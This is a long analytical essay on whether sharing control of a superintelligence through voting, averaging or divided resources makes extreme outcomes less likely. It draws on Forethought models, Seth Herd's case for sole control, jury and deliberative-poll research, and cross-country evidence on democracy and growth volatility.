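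People may also become better at strategic voting. Another reason the encyclopedia gives for doubting the theory is that ordinary voters may be unable to do the reasoning it requires, but an AI adviser could do it for them. This would help a group whose members all wanted the same thing, since the adviser could find the best combination of strategies and tell each engineer in the deployment example how to vote. But if people wanted different things, each faction's adviser could look for the false ranking that helped it most. For such groups, a vote between two options or a median along a single scale would be safer than a more elaborate ballot.

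## Does sharing control make extreme outcomes less likely?

People can share control by averaging their wishes, by letting a majority choose among them, or by dividing resources so that each person directs a share. These methods treat extreme wishes very differently.

Suppose ten people decide how much of the world's land a superintelligence should return to wilderness. Nine want 30 per cent and one wants 100 per cent. If they average their answers, every region becomes 37 per cent wilderness. If they vote, the figure is 30 per cent, and the person who wanted 100 per cent has no effect on it. If each of them controls a tenth of the land, nine tenths of it becomes 30 per cent wilderness, and the remaining tenth becomes entirely wilderness, so everybody there has to leave.

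If six people want to clear all of the land and four want to clear none, the average is 60 per cent, but a majority vote clears all of it. An average always lies between the most extreme wishes. A majority vote rejects an extreme wish that few people share, but adopts it in full if most people share it. If people divide the resources instead, each person can carry out even an extreme wish with their own share, which may be tolerable if it affects only that share and disastrous if it affects everyone.

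### When the middle is a bad place to be

Averaging narrows the spread of outcomes, except for the part that comes from correlated errors. Whether this helps depends on the average. Suppose humanity survives only if it follows a plan that scores at least 50 out of 100, and blending several people's plans produces one with their average score. If individual plans average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a randomly chosen dictator's plan succeeds about 69 per cent of the time, and an electorate's blend of 100 independent plans almost always succeeds. If individual plans average 40 with the same standard deviation, the dictator's plan succeeds about 31 per cent of the time and the electorate's blend almost never does, even though its score is far more predictable.

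A blend can also turn out much worse than the plans it combines. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth. One group wants a superintelligence to speed the asteroid up so that it passes in front of the planet, and another wants to slow it down so that it passes behind. Either plan would work alone. If the AI averages them, or gives each group half of the rockets, the asteroid hits the Earth. A majority vote avoids this because it picks one plan.

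*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, discusses when compromise works. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each would get most of what they wanted from the same resources. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have views that look more alike, but they can't combine their goals in this way and can do little better than split the resources.

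Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that a majority could ban something that matters little to it but enormously to a minority, like the mosque in Masley's imaginary town.

### One catastrophe and three kinds of controller

Majority choice seems safest when the danger is a single catastrophic option that few people want. Suppose each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of backing such an option. A single ruler picked at random would choose it 10 per cent of the time. A committee of eleven would choose it only if at least six members backed it, which would happen about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a very large electorate would almost never choose it.

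The protection comes from requiring a majority, not from the number of people. If any one of the eleven could cause the catastrophe alone, like the 1,000 owners of separate AI systems described earlier, the chance that at least one would do so is about 69 per cent. The same eleven people are hundreds of times safer than a random ruler if they decide by majority vote, but about seven times more dangerous if each can act alone.

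There is some evidence that 10 per cent is not an absurd figure. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked whether people should create a hell, if none exists, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Its analysis counts only respondents who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such a fate. These respondents made up 11 to 14 per cent of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

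These numbers probably overstate how many people would do it. The question is abstract, the samples came from online panels that do not represent whole countries, and only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion. Agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire is also very different from giving the order. But if a quarter of people really would give it, a committee of eleven would vote to do so about 3.4 per cent of the time, more than a hundred times as often as if 10 per cent of people would. An assembly of 101 would still do so less than once in a million votes. If the same people divided the resources instead of voting, up to a quarter of the resources would belong to people who wanted to build a hell.

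### What a shared shock does

All of this assumes that people are independent. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shock that affects everyone, such as a war, a terrorist attack or a brilliant propaganda campaign, and raises each person's chance of backing the catastrophe to 60 per cent. To keep the overall average at 10 per cent, let the chance be about 7.4 per cent when there is no shock:

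0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.10.

A random ruler is exactly as dangerous as before. But the shock comes 5 per cent of the time and gives the committee a 75 per cent chance of a majority for the catastrophe, so the committee now chooses it about 3.8 per cent of the time. A vast electorate chooses it whenever the shock comes. If the shock came 15 per cent of the time, and people were correspondingly less dangerous at other times, the electorate would choose the catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, which is more often than the random ruler would.

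| Who decides | Independent | 5% chance of a shock | 15% chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Committee of eleven | 0.03% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Vast electorate | almost never | 5% | 15% |

An individual can resist a shock that sways the majority. In the last column, four people in ten would still refuse during a shock, so a ruler chosen at random has a 40 per cent chance of refusing. If the same people voted, the electorate would not refuse, because those four in ten would be outvoted.

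In a straight vote between two options, a vast electorate can be at most twice as likely to choose catastrophe as a random member of it, whatever the shocks are like, and it can be far less likely. For example, if average support for the catastrophe is 10 per cent, a majority can back it at most 20 per cent of the time, because more frequent majorities would by themselves push the average above 10 per cent. This asymmetry seems to me the best general argument for the moderation claim, although doubling an already large risk would still be serious.

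No theorem gives the probability of a shock that captures a majority. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes ideologies that spread through whole populations, so that leaders and much of the public came to want the same war. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded, and AI-driven upheaval and persuasion could make such movements spread faster.

Adding voters does not reduce the risk from a shared shock, but holding votes at different times might. Suppose a drastic instruction needed majorities in two votes held some years apart. If a separate shock had to strike each time, the risk in the 5 per cent case would fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. A two-thirds threshold would also block the instruction if a shock raised support only to 60 per cent. A second vote helps much less against an ideology that lasts for decades, and in an emergency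 there may be no time to hold one.

### How many powerholders would be best?

These examples cover only whether a catastrophe happens. Sharing control might also affect how good the future is. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses a different model, in which people divide resources and trade them, to estimate how many powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future. The model assumes that there is a correct moral view, which some people would hold after reflection, and that the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources devoted to that view.

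The basic version has three types of people. *Bodhisattvas*, named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. *Rivals* want to use the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched cosmos. *Easygoers* want a good life in and around our galaxy and don't much care what happens beyond it.

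After the arrival of superintelligence, the powerholders hold an auction for space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy those. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves a fraction

*B*/(*R* + *B*)

of its possible value. If there are neither, it achieves almost nothing by this standard, because the easygoers leave nearly all of the universe unused.

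Suppose each powerholder has a probability *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival. With *N* powerholders, the expected value is then

[*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

The first bracket is the expected share of bodhisattvas among people of either type, and the second is the chance of having at least one such person. If each type occurs in one person in 10,000, the expected value is 0.0001 with one powerholder and 0.43 with 10,000. As more powerholders are added, it levels off just below 0.5.

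Forethought then adds *destroyers*, any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might, for example, set off a disaster that spreads through space or start a wasteful race to grab distant galaxies. The last column of the table shows the results if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Expected value | Standard deviation | Expected value with destroyers |
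|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

Adding powerholders beyond 10,000 barely changes the expected value when there are no destroyers, but the variance keeps falling. The bodhisattvas' share of distant space settles near one half instead of depending on who happens to be in the group. Low variance alone doesn't make an arrangement good, however. A single ruler has the smallest variance in the table but also the lowest expected value, because that ruler almost always produces a future worth nearly nothing by this measure.

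If a single destroyer is enough to cause disaster, the best group size at these rates is about 15,000. A group of a million is almost certain to include at least one destroyer.

### Where the range of 10,000 to 1,000,000 comes from

Nobody knows the true rates. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three rough figures: between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those start from the right intuitions. This gives a rate between one person in a million and one in four. At the low end, if rivals are about as rare, adding powerholders helps until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them.

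A second model gives a similar upper figure even if nearly everyone is a rival. Suppose each powerholder mostly wants something peculiar to themselves, but all care slightly about some shared good, such as preventing suffering. If each values a unit spent on the shared good only a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own project, no one acting alone will spend anything on it. But if 5,000 people each contribute one unit, each gets 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 units of value for giving up one. In general, if the shared good is worth a fraction *m* as much, a deal becomes worthwhile when more than 1/*m* people join. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one and one in a million, so the gains continue up to about a million powerholders.

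Other considerations point to smaller numbers. A lone ruler may hear only from people who depend on the ruler's favour, whereas powerful equals can argue back. Forethought expects ten to a hundred powerholders to provide most of the benefit of such challenges. A larger group is more likely to include someone who develops a rare moral insight and persuades the others of it, which might favour up to 10,000 powerholders. Destroyers also limit the number to about 10,000, if their rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Overall, Forethought arrives at a range of 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders.

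Forethought notes that its numbers depend heavily on the guessed rates, and that the model leaves out fairness, the illegitimacy of seizing power and the kind of person who does it, all of which favour sharing power more widely. Diversity probably also becomes more valuable if extra resources matter less and less under the correct moral view, as many people intuitively think they do. Forethought also thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because the others would see the danger and insist on guarantees. For these reasons, its best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest.

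The most important caveat is that the estimate assumes powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do. A real group that seized power would probably be colleagues, allies or members of one party, so its size would be a poor guide to its moral diversity. If 10,000 powerholders came from 100 cliques and everyone within a clique wanted the same thing, they would be equivalent to only 100 independent people, and the expected value would fall from 0.43 to 0.01. Destroyers would cluster as well, so a million people in cliques of a hundred would be much less likely than a million strangers to include one.

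The outcome also depends heavily on the share of people who are rivals. If one powerholder in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas get about a thousandth of distant space, however many powerholders there are. Superintelligence could increase the share of rivals by turning easygoers into rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that once people have all the ordinary comforts they want, they may turn to desires that have no limit, such as owning galaxies as collector's items or building larger monuments than someone else's.

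Another problem with dividing power is that powerholders can threaten one another. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if people rarely carry out such threats, the harm could cancel out much of the good in the future, particularly if extreme suffering takes few resources to produce. Someone who threatens destruction only because it is useful could do about as much damage as Forethought's destroyer, who wants destruction.

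Forethought's model does not support majority rule over everything. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas achieve something in an auction but would achieve nothing in a referendum. But if one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, the destroyers are lethal when each person can act alone and harmless when a majority has to agree. It seems sensible to let a majority forbid actions that would destroy or threaten what belongs to everyone, and to let people use their own shares as they wish within those limits. The difficulty would be stopping the majority from forbidding anything else it disliked.

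### Rulers are not random people

Whoever ends up in sole control of a superintelligence will probably have sought that position rather than been picked at random. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such a person is likely to be less moral than average, because people vary enormously in how kind they are and those willing to take over the world are more likely to have dark triad traits (narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and a lack of empathy). Some would also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson mainly compares a human takeover with an AI takeover, but this part of his argument applies just as well to a choice between human controllers.

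A little selection makes a big difference. In the earlier example, suppose the one person in ten who would back the catastrophe is three times as likely as anyone else to seize power. Among people who seize power, the share who would back it is then

(0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25.

If an electorate's members have an average 10 per cent chance of choosing the catastrophe, a majority vote will choose it at most 20 per cent of the time, whatever the pattern of shocks. This ruler is therefore more dangerous than a majority vote. A ruler's risk exceeds that 20 per cent limit once dangerous people are more than two and a quarter times as likely as others to take over.

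Fanatics may be an especially bad case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they are more willing than other people to attempt a violent seizure of power and better at carrying it out, since they will use methods that others refuse and may be ready to die for the cause. AI could weaken this kind of selection. If a coup required clever manipulation and almost no bloodshed, more ordinary people might attempt one, and technical foresight might matter more than a desire to dominate others. Nobody knows whether the typical usurper's values would then be better than average, worse or about the same.

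Selection affects groups too. A dictator chooses the members of the inner circle, so eleven of them are nothing like eleven independent committee members. Elections favour people who want power and are good at winning it. Choosing members by lottery removes the problem almost entirely, which is another reason to give some decisions to a citizens' assembly.

### Would secure power make a ruler better?

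On the other side, Davidson mentions that many people with dark triad traits behave badly because it gets them something, and that a world leader with extremely advanced technology would have less to gain from mistreating anybody. Seth Herd developed this idea into a much longer argument in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety publish. Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* concludes that one person in sole control of an obedient superintelligence might be less dangerous than power spread among many people.

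The argument starts from the claim that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. Past rulers behaved far worse than this suggests because their power was never secure. A king who lost the throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had strong reasons to be suspicious and ruthless. He also needed his subjects' labour. Herd thinks Russian nobles exploited their serfs mostly because freeing them would have been expensive, and that deliberate sadism was rare. Dictators also received terrible information. In the Soviet Union, a regional official promised to triple meat production and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that production then collapsed.

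A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have none of these excuses. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, machines would do the work, and the ruler could get honest advice on request. Making everyone else rich would cost the ruler almost nothing, so a person who cared even slightly about strangers would probably do it. Such a person would also tend to become better over decades or centuries of safety, reflection and criticism. Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that it makes a ruler's values more consistent, which is wonderful if they are good on balance and terrible if they are bad.

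Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to gain control. Herd admits great uncertainty, calls the plan at most the best of several bad options, and would prefer to delay building superintelligence.

The second half of the argument is that if many people had AI systems capable of inventing new weapons or building still more powerful AI, somebody vicious would eventually use one. Defence would have to beat attack for every possible weapon. The only other safeguard Herd identifies is surveillance of everyone, but whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that distributing the systems was supposed to prevent.

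### The replies

One commenter on Herd's post dismissed the evidence as "wishful thinking" and compared the argument to saying that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter argued that profit doesn't excuse a noble who tortures a serf for a small gain, because being willing to harm people for small gains is what being evil normally means. Herd answered that the argument is about a world where harming people brings no profit, and that someone can have weak principles without being a sadist.

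Herd's answer is partly right, since a person who steals when hungry may not steal when rich. But a ruler might still want obedience, admiration, religious conformity or revenge, and these conflict with other people's welfare even when goods are unlimited. Critics of concentrated power also point to King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians decently while running a murderous regime in the Congo, whose people had no power over him. Herd attributes the atrocities to the profits from rubber. Both explanations fit, so the example does little to show which is right.

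*AI centralization and the One Ring* gives a reason to expect security to make people worse. Most people behave well partly because others of roughly equal power can reward them, criticise them or refuse to work with them. On this account, power corrupts by insulating its holder from that pressure, and an absolutely secure ruler would be the most insulated person in history. Herd and this essay draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody could threaten the ruler, because Herd expects the loss of fear to matter more than the loss of accountability and the essay expects the reverse. Neither view can be tested directly, since there are no examples of perfectly secure rulers.

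The closest evidence on whether people become generous once they have enough is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. People also think they need more as they get richer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant noted that calling air conditioning a "basic need" would have been laughable two centuries ago, and doubted that anyone ever runs out of selfish wants and turns to altruism. Still, 6 per cent of a superintelligent economy could make every living person rich, so the billionaire comparison gives more reason to doubt an ideal future than a comfortable one.

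Another participant thought that even a selfish ruler would keep other people around, because most of what humans want beyond physical comfort involves other humans. Someone replied that a ruler could get attention and respect through fear, or from AI companions who were funnier and more attractive than any person. If so, humanity's survival would depend on whether the ruler still wanted human company.

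Another problem with Herd's reliance on honest advice is that an obedient AI would flatter a ruler who wanted flattery. Herd replies that the ruler would have to request this explicitly and would remember having done so, unlike someone who deceives themselves without noticing. But rulers have often chosen flatterers openly. Fanatics are the hardest case, because they are certain of their views and see doubt as betrayal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that they might endorse the same values even after ideal reflection, in which case centuries of safety would give them more time to act on those values without changing them.

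Suppose Herd is nevertheless right that a single ruler would bring about a very bad outcome only 1 to 10 per cent of the time. In the shared-shock example, a vast electorate produces such an outcome as often as a shock sways the majority, so it is safer than the ruler only if those shocks are rarer than the ruler's very bad outcomes. A firm believer in democracy might think they are, but the example shows why the size of the electorate can't be the reason.

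Herd's argument against spreading power is mostly about giving people separate AI systems, and it is strong there. It is much weaker against letting many people vote on the instructions to a single system, since that gives nobody a weapon of their own. Herd seems to agree, writing that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person because roughly averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values. Herd adds that it would be much better still if the public's preferences directed the group.

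## Have larger groups made less extreme decisions in practice?

The theory of moderation is about how to combine people's wishes, taking those wishes as given. But real groups usually talk before they decide, and talking can change what people want. *Group polarisation* is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most members of a council mildly favour letting a superintelligence run an army, debating it may leave them strongly in favour.

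Psychologists noticed the effect in 1961, when James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, found that groups recommended bigger risks than their members had alone. Later experiments showed that groups with cautious members became more cautious, so the effect isn't specific to risk-taking.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe two proposed causes, taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One is an unbalanced pool of arguments. If most members lean towards a plan, they will know more arguments for it than against it, and discussion lets everyone hear them. The other is social comparison. Someone who felt bolder than most people on an issue may discover that the rest of the group is just as bold, and move further to stay ahead or to fit in.

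### Juries that agreed on more than their members wanted

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 3,000 jury-eligible people in more than 500 mock juries of six. The juries considered punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. Each juror first privately recorded a dollar amount and a rating of how severe the punishment should be. Each jury then tried to agree on a verdict.

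On the severity scale, the juries polarised in the usual way, with discussion raising high ratings and lowering low ones. But discussion tended to raise dollar awards. Juries systematically awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and in 27 per cent of cases at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. Sunstein and colleagues think that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who argues for a lower award can easily seem to be excusing a careless company.

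Individual jurors' dollar awards were already erratic, and deliberation made awards more erratic still, which counts even more against the moderation claim. The median of six independent opinions should vary less from jury to jury than one juror's opinion does. Deliberation can have the opposite effect if it raises high awards more than low ones. Suppose the median juror wants $100,000 on one jury and $1 million on another. If discussion doubles the first figure and triples the second, the gap between the juries grows from $900,000 to $2.8 million.

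Dollar awards, unlike ratings on a scale, have no natural upper limit. Some instructions to a superintelligence would be open-ended in the same way, such as how many digital minds to create or how much of the galaxy to settle. Taking the median of private answers would avoid the juries' problem, but members could not learn from one another.

Like-minded groups are especially likely to polarise. For a 2007 paper, Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The two cities' views moved further apart, and views within each group became more alike. A ruling party's central committee would probably behave more like these groups than like a random sample of the public.

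### Discussion with balanced information

America in One Room, one of Fishkin's deliberative polls, was designed to counter both of Sunstein's causes. In September 2019, 523 registered American voters completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing papers, and the moderators of the small groups gave no hint of their own views. Participants recorded their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

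Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals on the agenda. Afterwards, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20 of them, including one where both parties ended up on the same side, the convergence was statistically significant compared with a control group of 844 people who did not take part. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The share of Democrats who wanted the government to fund a savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

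This is strong evidence that well-organised discussion can bring opponents together, but it does not show that an assembly's decisions will be more moderate, because people can converge on a position far from the middle. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), Democrats' average support for rejoining a Pacific trade agreement rose from 7.2 to 8.6, and Republicans' rose from 4.2 to 6.2. With the parties weighted equally, the overall average rose from 5.7 to 7.4. Calculated the same way, the average ended further from the middle of the scale than it began on 21 of the 26 proposals. These shifts may well have been right, since the middle of the scale is not necessarily the correct position.

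The changes were also short-lived. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that participants' policy views had largely reverted ten months later. The effect on voting lasted longer: after a year, participants favoured Biden over Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion doesn't undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a law that parliament can amend. But if an assembly had given a superintelligence an irreversible instruction that weekend, most of its members might have disagreed with it by the following summer.

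### Why shared power should make a country steadier

Evidence about whole countries is less controlled, but the stakes are closer to those of superintelligence. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. In their models, requiring several people's approval makes both bad and good projects less likely to go ahead.

Suppose someone proposes a major reform every year. Half of these reforms would raise economic growth by 4 percentage points, and the other half would lower it by 4. Each official approves a good reform 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other officials.

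| Approvals needed | Good reforms adopted | Bad reforms adopted | Average effect on growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 40% | +0.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Three out of three | 22% | 6% | +0.3 points | 1.5 points |

Requiring three approvals cuts the spread by almost half and lowers average growth by only a tenth of a point. Sah predicted in 1991 that centralised societies would therefore have more volatile histories. They might get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew, who oversaw Singapore's rise to wealth, or one like Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

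The prediction depends on the officials making separate mistakes. If they share errors, requiring unanimity protects less, as with a panel of AI advisers. In Li and Hai's model, which builds on Sah and Stiglitz, a committee of any fixed size behaves like one of its members if errors are almost perfectly correlated, whatever the voting threshold. A cabinet whose ministers all owe their jobs to the same dictator may come close to this.

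### Is growth steadier in democracies?

Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested Sah's prediction in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth varies more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and within the same country over time. Some measures of policy also vary more in autocracies. The best and worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to the blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, their figures imply that the variance of growth is 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, so the standard deviation is about twice as large.

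Some of this could come from false statistics. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with changes in their night-time lights in satellite data, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent. If every dictatorship multiplied its true growth rate by 1.35, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.8. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio of 4.5 to about 2.5, so exaggeration could explain much of the difference but not all. Dictatorships may also hide their disasters, which would make their growth look steadier than it was. According to the same blog post, the Communist bloc's figures look bogus in hindsight, and correcting them would probably strengthen the result.

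Wealth could also explain the link, since rich countries tend to be both stable and democratic. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, compared 98 to 151 countries in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, and adjusted for differences in religion, legal tradition, geography and climate. On their preferred adjustment, democracy reduced the standard deviation of yearly growth by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the decade.

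To allow for differences that they could not observe, Millemaci and colleagues also used each population's historical exposure to the Christian Church. According to one theory, the Church's medieval marriage rules broke up powerful clans and so helped participatory government develop. With this method, democracies were again steadier. When they excluded high-income countries, the estimates were still negative in every decade, but most were no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the Church affected modern stability only through democracy, which nobody can fully verify.

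*Democracy and Policy Stability* gives evidence on the mechanism that Sah and Stiglitz proposed. It measures how much countries' tax, spending and trade policies change over time, and finds that democracies change theirs less. This stability accounts for a large part of their steadier growth.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist dictatorships, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, which have working institutions, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. In data on 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.3 per cent in institutionalised dictatorships and 1.4 per cent in personalist ones. Growth varied much more in both kinds of dictatorship than in democracies.

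A ruling party with real internal checks did about as well on average growth as an electorate of millions. But the moderation claim is about the spread of outcomes, and growth varied more under the party. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the bad information dictators receive may partly explain why one-person rule performs worst. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, adds that autocracies differ in their leaders' personal qualities and in whose support the regime needs.

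### What happens when a leader dies

A country's growth and its choice of leader affect each other. Voters may vote out a government because of a recession, and growth can then improve even if the new leader does nothing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before and after each death.

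Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed more around the leaders' deaths they studied than at other times in the same countries. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature.

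China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. But across all 57 deaths the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because about as many countries did worse after losing their leader as did better. As the variance argument predicts, one-person rule made a country's growth depend on who the ruler was.

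*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) challenges part of this picture. It estimated each leader's effect on growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democrats. This result and Jones and Olken's could both be right, because leaders could matter even if growth varies too much by chance to show which ones did. Yearly growth in the countries Jones and Olken studied had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so over five years luck alone would typically move a country's average by 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. That is more than the estimated effect of an unusually good or bad autocrat.

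Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test with less risk of mistaking chance for leadership. They still found that political leaders had significant effects, particularly outside democracies.

### Famine and mass killing

Growth figures are weak evidence about the outcomes that matter most here. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and Sen writes that the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. No newspaper could correct this mistake, and no opposition party could use the deaths against the government. India, which was also poor, has had no famine on a comparable scale since independence.

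The rule has disputed exceptions. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Democracies have also tolerated slower disasters such as chronic malnutrition, which rarely makes headlines or brings down a government as a famine can. Sen and Jean Drèze compared India's death rate with the lower rate China later achieved. They calculated that ordinary hunger and disease in India caused as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total.

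Mass killing follows a similar pattern. In 2003 the political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or mass political murder was about three and a half times as likely to follow in autocracies as in democracies, after allowing for other risks such as earlier genocides and an exclusionary ideology.

Elected governments have nevertheless committed atrocities, usually against people who could not vote for them. The United States Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 by a narrow majority, and thousands of Cherokee died when soldiers forced them west. In the 1850s California's legislature paid for militia expeditions that killed Native Californians. About a million people died in Ireland after the potato crop failed in the 1840s, under a British parliament that answered to a small electorate, mostly in Britain,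 and to a lively press. Democracies have also killed many civilians abroad, as when the United States firebombed Tokyo in March 1945 and killed about 100,000 people in one night.

A worldwide electorate would leave fewer people without a vote than any of these governments did. It would still exclude future generations, animals, and any digital minds without political rights, and a superintelligence could affect all of them more than any government has.

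### Many voters, or institutions that restrain leaders?

Democracies differ from dictatorships in much more than how many people decide. They have independent courts, a free press and opposition parties, and many divide power among regions. Their citizens mostly choose leaders, not policies. If these institutions explain most of the difference in how extreme the two systems' decisions are, the historical record supports collective control much less.

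Voters in every Indian state elect their government, so comparing states can help separate the effect of the press from that of the vote. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess studied 16 states over the period 1958 to 1992. When food production fell, states with high newspaper circulation increased their public distribution of food by more than twice as much as states with low circulation. Voters in the high-circulation states were more likely to find out what their government was doing.

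Switzerland provides a more direct comparison between a large group and a small one. In many Swiss municipalities, citizens used to vote on whether individual immigrants could become Swiss. Court rulings then forced municipalities to give these decisions to their elected councils. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and found that naturalisations rose by about 60 per cent once the councils took over. The increase was largest for the groups that faced the most prejudice. Councillors had to give reasons for a rejection, unlike voters in a secret ballot, and a court could overrule them. On this question the smaller group treated a minority better, apparently because it was accountable for its decisions.

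Federalism limits damage in another way. If one of fifty states adopts a ruinous farming policy, the other 49 can still feed that state's people, and they learn what to avoid. This protection comes from states having different policies, so a country of the same size that set a single policy by national referendum would lack it, however many people voted.

Regular changes of government may be the most important difference. Suppose leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 2 points, and voters are no better than a lottery at choosing leaders. If a country has one ruler for twenty years, its average growth over that period has a standard deviation of 2 points. If it has five unrelated governments of four years each, the standard deviation is 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. The variance is then one fifth as large, roughly the difference Almeida and Ferreira reportedly found between dictatorships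 and democracies. The comparison is artificial, but it shows that growth could be much steadier in democracies even if voters had no collective wisdom. If voters also recognise bad governments after living under them and remove them sooner, average growth also rises.

### Correction after the fact

Elections mostly work by correcting past mistakes. Voters don't need to predict a policy's effects if they can wait to see them and then vote against whoever caused them. This may be why democracies have done well even though, as Caplan's survey suggests, many of their voters misunderstand economics. But correcting mistakes afterward gives no protection against an irreversible instruction to a superintelligence.

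A group that can reverse its mistakes can have a good record even if it makes them dangerously often. A democracy with a 5 per cent chance of making a terrible decision each year would look stable if it always undid the decision at the next election. If those decisions were permanent, it would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one within twenty years.

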